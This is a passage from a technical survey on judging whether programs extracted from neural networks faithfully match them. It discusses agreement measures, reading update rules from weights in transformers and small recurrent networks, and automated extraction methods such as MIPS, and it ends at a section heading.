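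If the answers are numbers, requiring exact equality is usually too strict, so the claim needs a tolerance. The small recurrent network with weights 0.98 and −1.01 rarely returns the exact maximum of a list, but on positive lists of any length its answer is within 3% of the maximum. Its state h never falls and never exceeds the largest item so far. When a new largest item x arrives, the network may replace h with 0.98x − 0.01h, which is at least 0.97x because h is smaller than x. Otherwise it keeps h, which happens only if 1.01h is at least 0.98x, so h is again at least 0.97x. The plain scan is therefore faithful to this network's outputs on positive lists at a tolerance of 3%, but not at 1%, since the network returns 7.81 on the list 3, 8.

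### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

Accuracy is the share of problems a solver gets right, and agreement is the share on which two solvers give the same answer. Suppose a network and its rewrite each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no problems right. If they fail on the same ten, they agree on all 100. If they have no failures in common, they agree on only 80. If their errors are independent, they would agree on about 82. Two solvers with accuracies a and b on yes-or-no problems can agree on any share between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|.

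A difference in accuracy can rule out a close match between two solvers. At a density of 4.2, NeuroSAT solves 58% of formulas and DetangledNeuroSAT solves 23%, so they both succeed or both fail on at most 65% of them.

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN, their program for building a decision tree by querying a trained network. They measured both the tree's accuracy and its agreement with the network. One task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6% of test examples and the tree on 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7%. Because there are only two possible answers, these figures imply that both were wrong on 3.75% of the examples, so the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes. On congressional voting records, the accuracies were 92.2%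 and 90.8%, the agreement was 95.9%, and the tree repeated about 83% of the network's mistakes.

Agreement on the network's mistakes is especially informative, because any good solver will match the network where the network is right. Zhou points out that on an input the network gets wrong, extracted rules can either copy the mistake or give the correct answer. Someone who wants an accurate and readable model should therefore ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy and treat a rewrite that is more accurate than the network as defective. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using correct answers to score faithfulness. Reporting agreement separately for the network's successes and failures follows this advice, because the correct answers are used only to sort the inputs.

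### Several right answers, and solvers that use chance

Many problems given to neural solvers have more than one right answer. The four-clause formula in the opening section has two satisfying assignments, which differ only in x₂, so a network and its rewrite could both solve it and still return different answers. The claim therefore has to define a match. If a match means that both found a solution, any good solver will pass. If it means that both found the same assignment, a rewrite could follow the network's method closely and still fail, since ten variables that can each take either value already allow 1,024 solutions. A compromise is to count the share of variables that have the same value in both answers.

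Some differences are only a matter of notation. A round trip through n stops can be written in 2n ways, because it can start at any stop and run in either direction. AM usually sweeps anti-clockwise and POMO clockwise, so they could trace the same loop but list the stops in a different order. Comparing loops is enough to judge the quality of the routes, but a study of how the solvers build them should compare the ordered lists.

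If a solver uses chance, comparing single runs can mislead. Suppose a network returns each of two satisfying assignments half the time. A rewrite that does the same will match it in half of all paired runs. But so will a rewrite that always returns the first assignment. To tell these rewrites apart, we have to compare probabilities, for instance with the total variation distance:

distance(x) = ½ · sum over all answers y of |P_N(y on x) − P_R(y on x)|

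It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no answer in common. Here the random rewrite is at distance 0 from the network and the fixed one is at distance ½.

The rewrite must be compared with the network on each input separately. A network that always answers yes to half of the formulas and no to the other half has the same overall frequencies as a coin toss, but it is at distance ½ from the coin on every formula. Shoham and colleagues fitted the flip probabilities in Textbook NeuroSAT to pooled counts, which can hide this kind of mismatch.

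### Step agreement

To compare the steps of a network with those of an algorithm, we need a translation τ that turns each network state h into a state of the algorithm. Write F for one step of the network and G for one step of the algorithm. Step agreement then requires

τ(F(h)) = G(τ(h))

for every state h that arises on the stated inputs. Translating the state and then taking the algorithm's step must give the same result as taking the network's step and then translating. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call a translation with this property consistent. The starting states must also correspond, and the final answer must be the same whether we read it from h or from τ(h).

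The choice of translation limits which algorithms can pass. Suppose we translate NeuroSAT's states into assignments using only the sign of each literal's first score. Two runs on the same formula may then reach the same assignment with different scores. If the network next flips a variable in one run but not the other, no deterministic rule based only on the assignment can match both. The translation would have to keep more of the score, or the rule would have to use randomness.

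Researchers can also report step agreement as the share of steps that match, but small error rates compound over a run. If each step has a 99% chance of matching, and mismatches are independent and never corrected, a run of 26 steps has a 77% chance of matching throughout, and a run of 500 steps has less than a 1% chance. A report should therefore state whether the rewrite ran on its own from the start or was reset to the network's current state before every step.

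### Intervention agreement

An intervention changes a value in the middle of a run. For an interchange intervention, we choose a base input b and a source input s. We run the rewrite on b, but replace one intermediate value v with the value it has on s. In the network, we run b and replace the corresponding part of the state, h_v, with the one from the run on s. Intervention agreement requires

N(b, with h_v taken from s) = R(b, with v taken from s)

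for every pair b and s. The share of pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

We can run the scan and the small recurrent network with weights 1 and −1 on the base list 3, 8, 5, 6 and the source list 30, 1, 20, 2. After two items, the scan's "best" is 8 on the base and 30 on the source. If we copy the 30 into the base run, the scan and the network both return 30.

The tournament computes the winner of the second pair, an intermediate value that the scan lacks. This value is 6 on the base list and 20 on the source list. Copying the 20 into the base run makes the tournament return 20. The network cannot reproduce this because its state on the source list is 30 throughout, so there is no 20 to copy. The tournament therefore fails this test even though it gives the same output as the network on every list.

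### Which claims imply which

If step agreement holds at every step, output agreement follows on all the stated inputs, because the starting states correspond and each step preserves the correspondence. The converse is false, since the tournament matches every output but no translation can recover the winner of its second pair from a state that contains only the number 30.

Step agreement does not guarantee intervention agreement. Suppose we add to the small network a second number, g, that also tracks the maximum but doesn't affect h or the output. If the translation reads "best" from g, the network agrees with the scan at every step of every ordinary run. But if we copy a 30 into g during the base run, the corresponding change to "best" makes the scan return 30, while the network still returns 8. Step agreement misses this difference because it covers only states that ordinary runs reach,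 and no list produces a state with h at 8 and g at 30.

Intervention agreement on every pair implies output agreement, because the pairs include each input with itself, where the intervention changes nothing. A high score on a sample of pairs does not guarantee output agreement. Intervention agreement also does not imply step agreement. For example, a rewrite might count the items and never use the count. If we match the count to a neuron that doesn't affect the output, intervening on either one changes nothing, so the test passes even if the neuron never holds the count.

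More than one candidate algorithm may show perfect intervention agreement with the same network. Méloux and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive-or (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). Both of the candidate algorithms they tested matched perfectly, each at several places in the network.

The result also depends on which translations we allow between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove under fairly weak assumptions that any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task with untrained, randomly initialised models. A claim of faithfulness is therefore meaningful only if we limit the kind of translation before the test.

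Researchers often allow only linear translations, which use weighted sums of the state's numbers, but these can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear translation can combine this neuron with the direction in the state that controls the verb. Copying the combined quantity from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can then change the verb, as if the model used gender to choose it. In this example, ordinary outputs would expose the mistake, because the unaltered model still writes "is" after "the woman". But they also found such false matches in trained models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition.

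### Whether "the same algorithm" has one meaning

None of these definitions quite captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". Step agreement can be too strict. Blass and colleagues describe a variant of Euclid's method that replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller one. It goes from 48 and 18 directly to 18 and 6, because the nearest multiple of 18 to 48 is 54, which is 6 away. The usual version passes through 18 and 12 first. On some inputs the two versions share only their first and last states, yet people call both the Euclidean algorithm.

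Requiring only that outputs agree is too loose, since it would make all correct sorting methods the same algorithm. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky treats an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same, and accepts that the boundaries are subjective. Blass and colleagues doubt that such classes exist even for one person with one purpose, because changes that look harmless can add up to a substantial difference, as they do with quicksort. Precise definitions are possible for narrow classes of programs, and *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) offers one for programs that turn a fixed number of bits into a fixed number of bits.

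For networks, the level of description matters most. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proves that if we can choose this level freely, any two networks with the same outputs count as running the same algorithm, because we can always describe both as a single step from input to answer.

They also show that sameness can come in degrees. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates. They then built 100 networks for each procedure, all with an accuracy above 96%, so accuracy would distinguish the two groups poorly or not at all. They also scored the networks' similarity based on how well a linear map can turn one network's internal states into another's. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01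 between the sorting procedures and the other two.

So we can name the intermediate values the rewrite uses, give the translation, and say which kind of agreement holds, without settling whether the network and the rewrite are "the same algorithm".

### Why length matters as well

A rewrite can pass all these tests without explaining anything. Sun and Toneva's task has ten billion possible lists, and a table of the network's answer for each one would match its outputs perfectly. The network's weights printed as code would match them too and pass every step and intervention test, using a translation that changes nothing. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that a network is trivially an interpretation of itself, but call that interpretation "not very useful".

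Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. That would be a welcome result for a neural solver, and it is possible without copying the weights. For example, "sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10" can give the same answers as a large network and is much shorter.

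Rudin's objection has more force against approximate explanations. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, a reader cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. The explanation may also use different information than the model does. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that used race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may have used only those.

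A useful rewrite must therefore be short as well as faithful, but the number of lines alone is a poor measure of length. A program that looks up its answer in a table needs only one line if we don't count the table. Researchers should also report how many constants they copied from the weights or fitted to the network's behaviour. The altered scan has two, 0.98 and 1.01, since its 0.01 follows from the second. Craven and Shavlik counted both the branching points and the symbols in their trees. TREPAN's trees for recognising protein-coding DNA averaged 10 branching points and 36 symbols and agreed with the network on 92.4% of examples. A standard method that learned trees directly from the data needed 155 of each.

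Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to list the qualities of a good explanation, and distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, however complicated each one is. Conciseness is the length of the description in bits, given what the reader already knows, so "run CDCL" is concise only for someone who knows CDCL. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, and no general procedure can compute it. They see promise in compact proofs, which take several of the qualities on their list into account.

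They also want explanations to be hard to vary. Their criterion is that no small edit should increase

log(probability of the observed data under the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

This guards against patching. Suppose a rewrite disagrees with the network on 10 of 1,000 test inputs, and someone adds a line of code to handle each one. Agreement on those 1,000 inputs rises to 100%, but the program is ten lines longer and will probably still disagree with the network on about 1% of new inputs.

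## Reading an update rule out of the weights

Shoham and colleagues studied NeuroSAT's internal states and had to guess at the rule that produces them. The weights contain that rule, and sometimes they follow a pattern simple enough to write down. Researchers can then replace the weights with the exact pattern, check that the idealised network still works, and derive an algorithm from it by algebra.

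### EAGLE: filling in a missing block

The clearest example comes from Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing corner of a table of numbers. Each table has 20 rows and 20 columns, divided into four blocks:

```
A  C        A: 18 × 18     C: 18 × 2
B  D        B:  2 × 18     D:  2 × 2
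```

The network receives A, B and C, with zeros in place of D. It can predict D because the researchers generate each table so that the bottom two rows are weighted sums of the top 18, with the same weights in every column. If W holds these weights, then B = W·A and D = W·C, apart from noise added to half of the tables. A statistician would use ordinary linear regression to estimate W from A and B, then apply W to C. The researchers trained the network only by comparing its answer with the true D, without using W.

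The transformers use a simplified form of attention that multiplies matrices without the usual step of turning scores into averages. With Z for the whole table, a layer with one attention head computes

Z ← Z + mask(Z·P·Zᵀ)·Z·Q

where P and Q are 20 × 20 tables built from the learned weights, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Z·P·Zᵀ contains a score for each pair of rows, and the mask deletes the scores that would let information flow out of the two incomplete rows. A layer with several heads adds up their contributions, each with its own P and Q.

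### From 800 weights to three

Lutz and colleagues simplified the trained network in stages while monitoring its error. They first pruned it, removing parts that make little difference. Cutting the heads per layer from eight to one hardly changed the error on new tables. They then set to zero every weight whose size was less than 1.5 times the average in its table. Finally, they clustered the weights, replacing similar values with a single shared value. Two values were enough for P and three for Q.

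The simplified tables are almost diagonal. P has one number, p, in the first 18 diagonal positions and zeros everywhere else. Q has a number q in the first 18 diagonal positions and another, r, in the last two. The 800 entries of P and Q in each layer therefore reduce to three numbers, and multiplying out the blocks gives

A ← A + pq·A·Aᵀ·A  and  B ← B + pq·B·Aᵀ·A

C ← C + pr·A·Aᵀ·C  and  D ← D + pr·B·Aᵀ·C

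Each line applies the same operation to the top and bottom rows, so Lutz and colleagues call this a two-line rule, and they named it EAGLE. The rule subtracts because the products pq and pr are negative.

This works because the updates change the top and bottom rows in the same way, so B stays equal to W·A and D − W·C keeps its starting value. D starts at zero, so that value is −W times the original C. If the updates shrink C to zero, D must end at that value, which is the missing block with its sign reversed. For example, if the blocks are single numbers with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the missing entry is 6, and one step with pr = −1 gives C = 0 and D = −6. The published pseudocode returns D without changing the sign back, so running it as printed gives the negative of the right answer.

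### One step by hand

C shrinks at different speeds in different directions, depending on the singular values of A, which are the factors by which A stretches space along perpendicular directions. In a direction with singular value σ, each step removes a share of C proportional to σ². If the largest singular value is 1,000 times the smallest, as is typical of the training tables, the share removed per step is a million times smaller in the slowest direction than in the fastest.

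The update to A fixes this by making the singular values more equal. With a step factor a in place of −pq, it changes each one from σ to σ − a·σ³. If a is 0.5 and A has singular values 1 and 0.5, they become

1 − 0.5·1 = 0.5  and  0.5 − 0.5·0.125 = 0.4375

so their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.14. Large values shrink much more than small ones because of the cube.

This update is closely related to the Newton–Schulz method, a classical way of inverting matrices using only multiplication. In the relevant version, each step replaces every singular value σ with (3σ − σ³)/2, which pushes them all towards 1. With a step factor of 1/3, EAGLE replaces σ with σ − σ³/3, which is two thirds of the Newton–Schulz value. The two methods therefore produce the same ratios between singular values if we rescale A after each step so that its largest singular value is 1. Starting from a ratio of 2, the next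 four are about 1.45, 1.15, 1.03 and 1.001. A factor of 0.5 does better on the first step but then overshoots, making the smaller value the larger one, and its second and third ratios are 1.08 and 1.06.

Lutz and colleagues prove that, for the factor 1/3, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the initial ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. Von Oswald and colleagues, among others, had already found the same update in a version of the task with a single missing number. They interpreted it as gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting an estimate of W to reduce its error) on data that the network first conditions. Lutz and colleagues object to this interpretation, arguing that the network never holds an estimate of W and that it conditions the data throughout the run.

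### The fitted constants and the remaining error

The algebra determines the form of the rule but not the sizes of its steps. Lutz and colleagues measured the step sizes in the trained networks and found factors of about 1/s² for A and B and 1.9/s² for C and D, where s is roughly the largest singular value at a given layer across a training batch of 1,024 tables. The constants 1 and 1.9 are fitted, and so is s, because training fixes it before the network receives a new table, although Lutz and colleagues call the rule parameter-free.

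The published algorithm replaces s with the largest singular value of the table it is working on. With the fitted constants, its first step would turn that singular value σ into σ − σ³/σ², which is zero. A would then have no information left in that direction, and the rule could never correct the corresponding part of C. The trained network mostly avoids this because the typical table has smaller singular values than the batch maximum, so its steps are smaller. The convergence proof avoids it by using the constants 1/3 and 1 instead of the fitted 1 and 1.9, so the proof does not apply to the trained network.

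The two procedures also fail on different inputs. The network's fixed scale is too small for tables with unusually large singular values, and Lutz and colleagues attribute occasional spikes in the training error to such tables. An algorithm that sets its scale separately for each table and uses safe constants would handle them.

To measure step agreement, Lutz and colleagues compared the transformer's whole table with the extracted rule's after each layer, over ten training runs. The mean squared difference per entry peaked at 5.27 × 10⁻⁴ after the second layer and fell to 2.16 × 10⁻⁴ after the fourth. The square root of the peak gives a typical error of about 0.023, which is several per cent of the usual entry in the original tables (around 0.3 or 0.4). This is good agreement for a rule with so few constants, though well short of an exact match.

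The same update appeared in two restricted versions of the network. In one, the table is spread over several simulated machines, each with its own attention head, and only the columns containing C and D pass between them. In the other, attention must pass the 18 complete columns through a bottleneck of five numbers. The peak differences were even smaller, at 1.40 and 0.14 in 10,000. But in the bottleneck version, a random-looking matrix replaces the clean diagonal, so the rule has to include a random projection of the data.

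### Idealised networks for modular addition

Modular addition works like addition on a twelve-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Swaroop (2026) used it to test an idealised network directly in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*. The trained networks add two numbers modulo 97 and have one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons. Each neuron has 97 weights for the possible values of the first number, 97 for those of the second, and 97 leading to the possible answers.

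A neuron's weights, plotted in order, usually form three waves with the same frequency. The two input waves are almost square, jumping between a positive and a negative level. A wave's phase is how far it is shifted along. The output wave's phase is the sum of the two input phases. In the idealised version, the neuron is active only if both inputs fall on the positive parts of their waves. It then changes each answer's score according to the height of its output wave at that answer. Because the phases add in this way, the contributions to the correct answer's score are positive on average, while those to any wrong answer's score tend to cancel across neurons with different frequencies.

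To test this account, Swaroop kept only one frequency and three phases for each neuron, which reduced 74,496 weights to 1,024 numbers. Swaroop replaced the input weights with exact square waves and the output weights with exact cosine waves, then ran the network again without further training.

| Trained network | Its accuracy | Accuracy of idealised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct training labels | 99.98% | 99.92% |
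| 30% of training labels corrupted | 0.40% | 95.8% |
| Correct labels, stopped after memorising the training pairs | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| Correct labels, tanh neurons instead of relu | 99.6% | 0.8% |

In the first case, the network and its copy must give the same answer on at least 99.9% of the test pairs, so the copy is faithful to the network's outputs. In the second, they can agree on at most 4.6%, because the copy is usually right and the network almost never is. The copy therefore does not describe what the noisy network does. It does show that the noisy network's weights contain the frequencies and phases needed for correct addition, although other features of the weights have more effect on the output. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1% accuracy, which is chance level, so the procedure does not supply the answer.

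The tanh networks show that the test can expose a wrong pattern. Their waves are just as regular, but the output phase often differs from the expected one by half a turn, which flips the sign of the neuron's contribution to the output. An idealised copy with square input waves performs addition no better than chance.

However, more than one pattern gives high accuracy. Cosine input waves gave 99.96% for the networks trained on correct labels, slightly more than the square waves that the real weights resemble, so Swaroop had to compare both shapes with the weights themselves to decide between them. The individual phases are not essential. Networks built from scratch with random phases that obey the sum rule were 98.5% accurate with 256 neurons and almost perfect with 512. A short program could therefore generate a working adder without copying any numbers from the trained one. It would use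 the same method but would not reproduce the trained network's particular mistakes.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can share a pattern in their weights and still use it differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and the other had constant attention, which gives every item the same fixed weight. Both learned to represent the numbers as points on several circles. On each circle, the number a is at angle w·a, where w depends on the circle.

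The network with ordinary attention runs what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It adds the angles of a and b by multiplying their coordinates, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w·(a + b − c))

The constant-attention network runs the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices, and the network finds the slice that contains the midpoint. Its score for c is

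|cos(w·(a − b)/2)| · cos(w·(a + b − c))

Both formulas are highest when c is the correct sum, but the extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two points approach opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by combining several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

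Three measurements separated the algorithms:

| | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the score's response to small changes in a's and b's representations | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Independence of the correct answer's score from a − b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when restricted to the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The first of these arises because the midpoint responds the same way to a change in either input. The second follows from the extra factor in the pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues also restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared all its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had seen only the circles could easily have attributed the clock algorithm to both networks, since earlier work had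 found it in similar ones.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that use neither algorithm, and sharp switches between the clock and the pizza as they varied a network's width and attention strength. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. In one pizza network, a group of neurons that responds strongly to a number also responds to the numbers about four places away. This group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and groups with other spacings eliminate most of those. At this level of description the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, but the description omits the difference that explains why the pizza has trouble with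 opposite points.

### A partial reading of a Sokoban player

The networks described so far have one kind of layer and solve tasks with compact formulas. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tried to read the weights of a much more complicated network that plays Sokoban. The player in Sokoban pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network learned from rewards alone. Its state consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board.

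Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and found 59 that represent planned movement. A high value in a "right" channel, for instance, means a box or the player will later move right from that square. Another 16 hold the next move or the positions of objects. They could not interpret the remaining 21.

The channels affect one another through kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. Many kernels have a recognisable purpose. Some start a path at a box or a target. Others extend it by one square, forwards from the box or backwards from the target, and weaker ones let it turn a corner. Walls produce negative values, and the same kernels carry these back along the path, erasing a route that leads nowhere. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one dominates.

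To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly cleared the stored values of some channels while the network played. Clearing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels cleared doesn't fully explain the difference. They also strengthened the path-extending kernels by a factor of 1.4, which let the network solve a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Four other trained networks showed the same main mechanisms.

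This is strong evidence for the parts of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, but those parts do not form a program that could replace it. They call their work a partial reverse-engineering. The clean kernel patterns they display are averages, and most individual kernels are shifted or include an extra square or two. Nobody has replaced all the kernels with the ideal pattern and run the network again, as Swaroop did for addition, so we don't know how much of the network's play depends on the irregularities and the 21 unexplained channels.

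### Simplifying the network before reading it

Another option is to look for a simpler network that can do the same task. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) does this with networks that change some of their own weights as they run. In one task, the network must pick the higher-ranked of two items from a hidden ranking, and it gets feedback after each choice. It practises only on neighbours in the ranking, such as A and B or B and C, and must then judge pairs that are not neighbours, such as B and E.

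Their procedure has four steps:

1. Retrain the network with fewer and fewer components to find the simplest design that still performs the task.
2. Record the internal activity of a successful network.
3. Replace components with simple idealised versions wherever this preserves the behaviour of interest.
4. Analyse the idealised network mathematically and write down the algorithm.

For the ranking task, the simplest design has a single layer with fixed and changeable weights. The fixed weights for the left and right items are opposites, so the network subtracts one item's score from the other's. The extracted algorithm, slightly reworded, is:

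```
give every item a small random score; copy the scores into L and R
for each pair shown, with i on the left and j on the right:
    r := L[i] − R[j]
    choose i if r > 0, otherwise choose j
    if the choice was wrong:
        L[i] := L[i] − η·r
        R[j] := R[j] + η·r
```

Suppose η = 0.7, L[i] = 0.05 and R[j] = −0.03, and j ranks higher than i. The difference is 0.08, so the algorithm wrongly chooses i. The update changes the scores to −0.006 and 0.026, and the next time this pair appears, the algorithm chooses j. After enough corrections, the scores follow the ranking, so the algorithm can also compare items it has never seen together.

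The algorithm describes the idealised minimal network. Levine and colleagues report 98.6% accuracy on the unseen pairs for their best-performing design, which has two learning signals, but they did not extract an algorithm from it. They also simplified the learning signal to be zero after every correct choice, and they note that the original signal may produce further behaviour.

The extracted algorithm differs more from the full networks on a second task, in which the network learns two separate rankings and then sees one pair that joins them. The algorithm changes only the scores of the two items shown, so it cannot move the rest of a list. Yet the full networks, trained only on single rankings, ordered items from the two lists correctly in 92% to 98% of test cases. To explain this, Levine and colleagues had to analyse a different minimal network with a second set of changeable weights,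 which lets it recall items previously shown with the current ones. Simplifying the network for the first task had removed this ability, and accuracy on that task did not reveal the loss.

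## Turning hidden states or observed decisions into a program

Reading a rule out of the weights depended on people recognising a pattern in them. Other methods automate more of this work and produce executable code. Some require the network's internal states, some require control over its design and training, and others require only its decisions.

### MIPS: from a recurrent network to a finite-state machine

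*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, an automatic method for turning small recurrent networks into Python programs. MIPS assumes that a network trained on bits or whole numbers is a finite-state machine, which moves between a limited set of distinct states according to a table.

After each update, the network computes an output from its new state. MIPS has four stages:

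1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found that solves the task with 100% accuracy on a test batch.
2. Simplify the weights by changing the coordinates that describe the state, which leaves the answers unchanged. Then round every weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Collect the states from many runs, sort them into clusters or grid points, and label each with bits or whole numbers.
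4. Write the network's behaviour as a table of labels, find short formulas that reproduce the table, and put them into a loop.

Take running parity, where the network must report after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 the right outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. Suppose the trained network's state is a single number that starts at 0 and always stays close to either 0 or 1.3. MIPS could label the two clusters 0 and 1 and record this table:

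| State a | Input x | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The new state is the exclusive-or of a and x, and the output equals the new state. The program is therefore

```
a := 0
for each bit x:
    a := a xor x
    output a
```

Swapping the two labels would also work, but the program would then have to start with a = 1 and output "not a". MIPS tries every labelling and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways to label four clusters with two bits, 40,320 ways to label eight with three bits, and about 21 trillion ways to label sixteen with four bits, so this search is feasible only for very small states.

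Hidden states that encode whole numbers lie on an evenly spaced grid. For example, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are separated by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can label them 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The second stage makes the program much easier to read by expressing the same behaviour in different coordinates. For the sum of the last five numbers, the program extracted without this stage has starting values such as 198 and 483 and updates such as d := −b + e − x + 472. With it, the program keeps the last five numbers in five variables, shifts them along at each step and adds them up.

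### Which tasks MIPS could and could not solve

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the other 30 failed at extraction. The successes include running parity, sums of up to seven recent numbers, and binary addition, for which MIPS recovered the schoolbook method with a carry bit. The failures include addition in bases 3 to 7, addition modulo 4 to 8, and checking whether parentheses balance.

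MIPS also failed on the running maximum, which the small recurrent network described earlier computes with two weights. So a task can have a very simple solution that is still hard to recover from a trained network.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. Sometimes the states almost form a grid, but noise puts a few wrong entries in the table. A person could spot the intended formula, but the automatic search finds none that fits every entry. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stores continuous quantities and isn't a finite-state machine.

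When extraction succeeds, the program and the network agree on the tested inputs because both get them all right. The formulas also come from the network's state changes, so the program should follow the same steps as the network if the clusters capture everything that affects those steps. This is a stronger reason to consider the program faithful than correctness alone. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, wrote correct programs for 30 of the tasks, but it worked from examples, so its programs don't describe any particular network.

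Michaud and colleagues also used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the adder program they extracted is correct for binary numbers of any length, but the proof does not cover the network.

MIPS is hard to use on an existing solver mainly because its first stage searches for a small network that is easy to read. Someone who must explain a network already in use cannot choose a smaller one. An alternative is to build a finite-state machine by querying the network, and to correct the machine whenever the two disagree on an input.

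### Networks designed to be read

Researchers who can choose a model's design can make it easier to extract a program from it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this with the Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code*. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its results to the same list of numbers, so different quantities can overlap. The Discrete Transformer instead appends each result as a separate variable. Its attention heads only copy a value from one position to another, and its small internal networks usually combine two variables into a new one. Early in training, each choice of what to copy or combine is a blend of several options, which gradually narrows to one.

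The extraction then treats each part separately. For an attention head, it tests whether the head always copies from a fixed number of positions back, or copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For a small internal network, it records inputs and outputs and searches for a formula that fits them. Finally, it works backwards from the output, substituting these formulas and dropping variables with negligible weight.

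For the parity of the last two bits, with x for the current bit and p for the previous one, the extracted program amounts to

```
v := 3.57·(p − 0.41)·(x − 0.41) − 0.61
output := −0.56·v + 0.17·x + 0.17·p
```

All four combinations of bits give an output within 0.02 of the right answer. Multiplying out the expression and rounding its coefficients gives x + p − 2xp, which is exactly exclusive-or for bits.

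On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, 20 of the extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 21 for MIPS. The lowest accuracy was 0.02, for predicting motion in a magnetic field. The new method also reached only 0.99 on binary addition, where MIPS succeeded. Unlike MIPS, it can handle continuous quantities, and its typical errors were below 0.01 on five further tasks, including a moving average and a damped oscillation. The selection of tasks favoured the method, because Zhang, Bi and colleagues left out those whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes.

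The restrictions also limit what the network can compute. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows. The experiments used only small models.

The design can determine which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer usually computes p + relu(x − p), the same rule that the small recurrent network applies to each item. A version without the internal networks that do arithmetic instead learned an attention head that copies the larger number. Both methods are correct, so a program extracted from a Discrete Transformer is poor evidence about how an ordinary transformer solves the same task.

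*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts programs from some ordinary transformers that have already been trained. The method first rewrites the network in a dialect of RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. The intermediate variables in this version refer to readable things such as symbols and positions. The method then looks for a compact program. It recovered simple programs from small transformers trained on formal problems, specifically those that also worked on inputs longer than any in their training data.

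### Starting from a known algorithm

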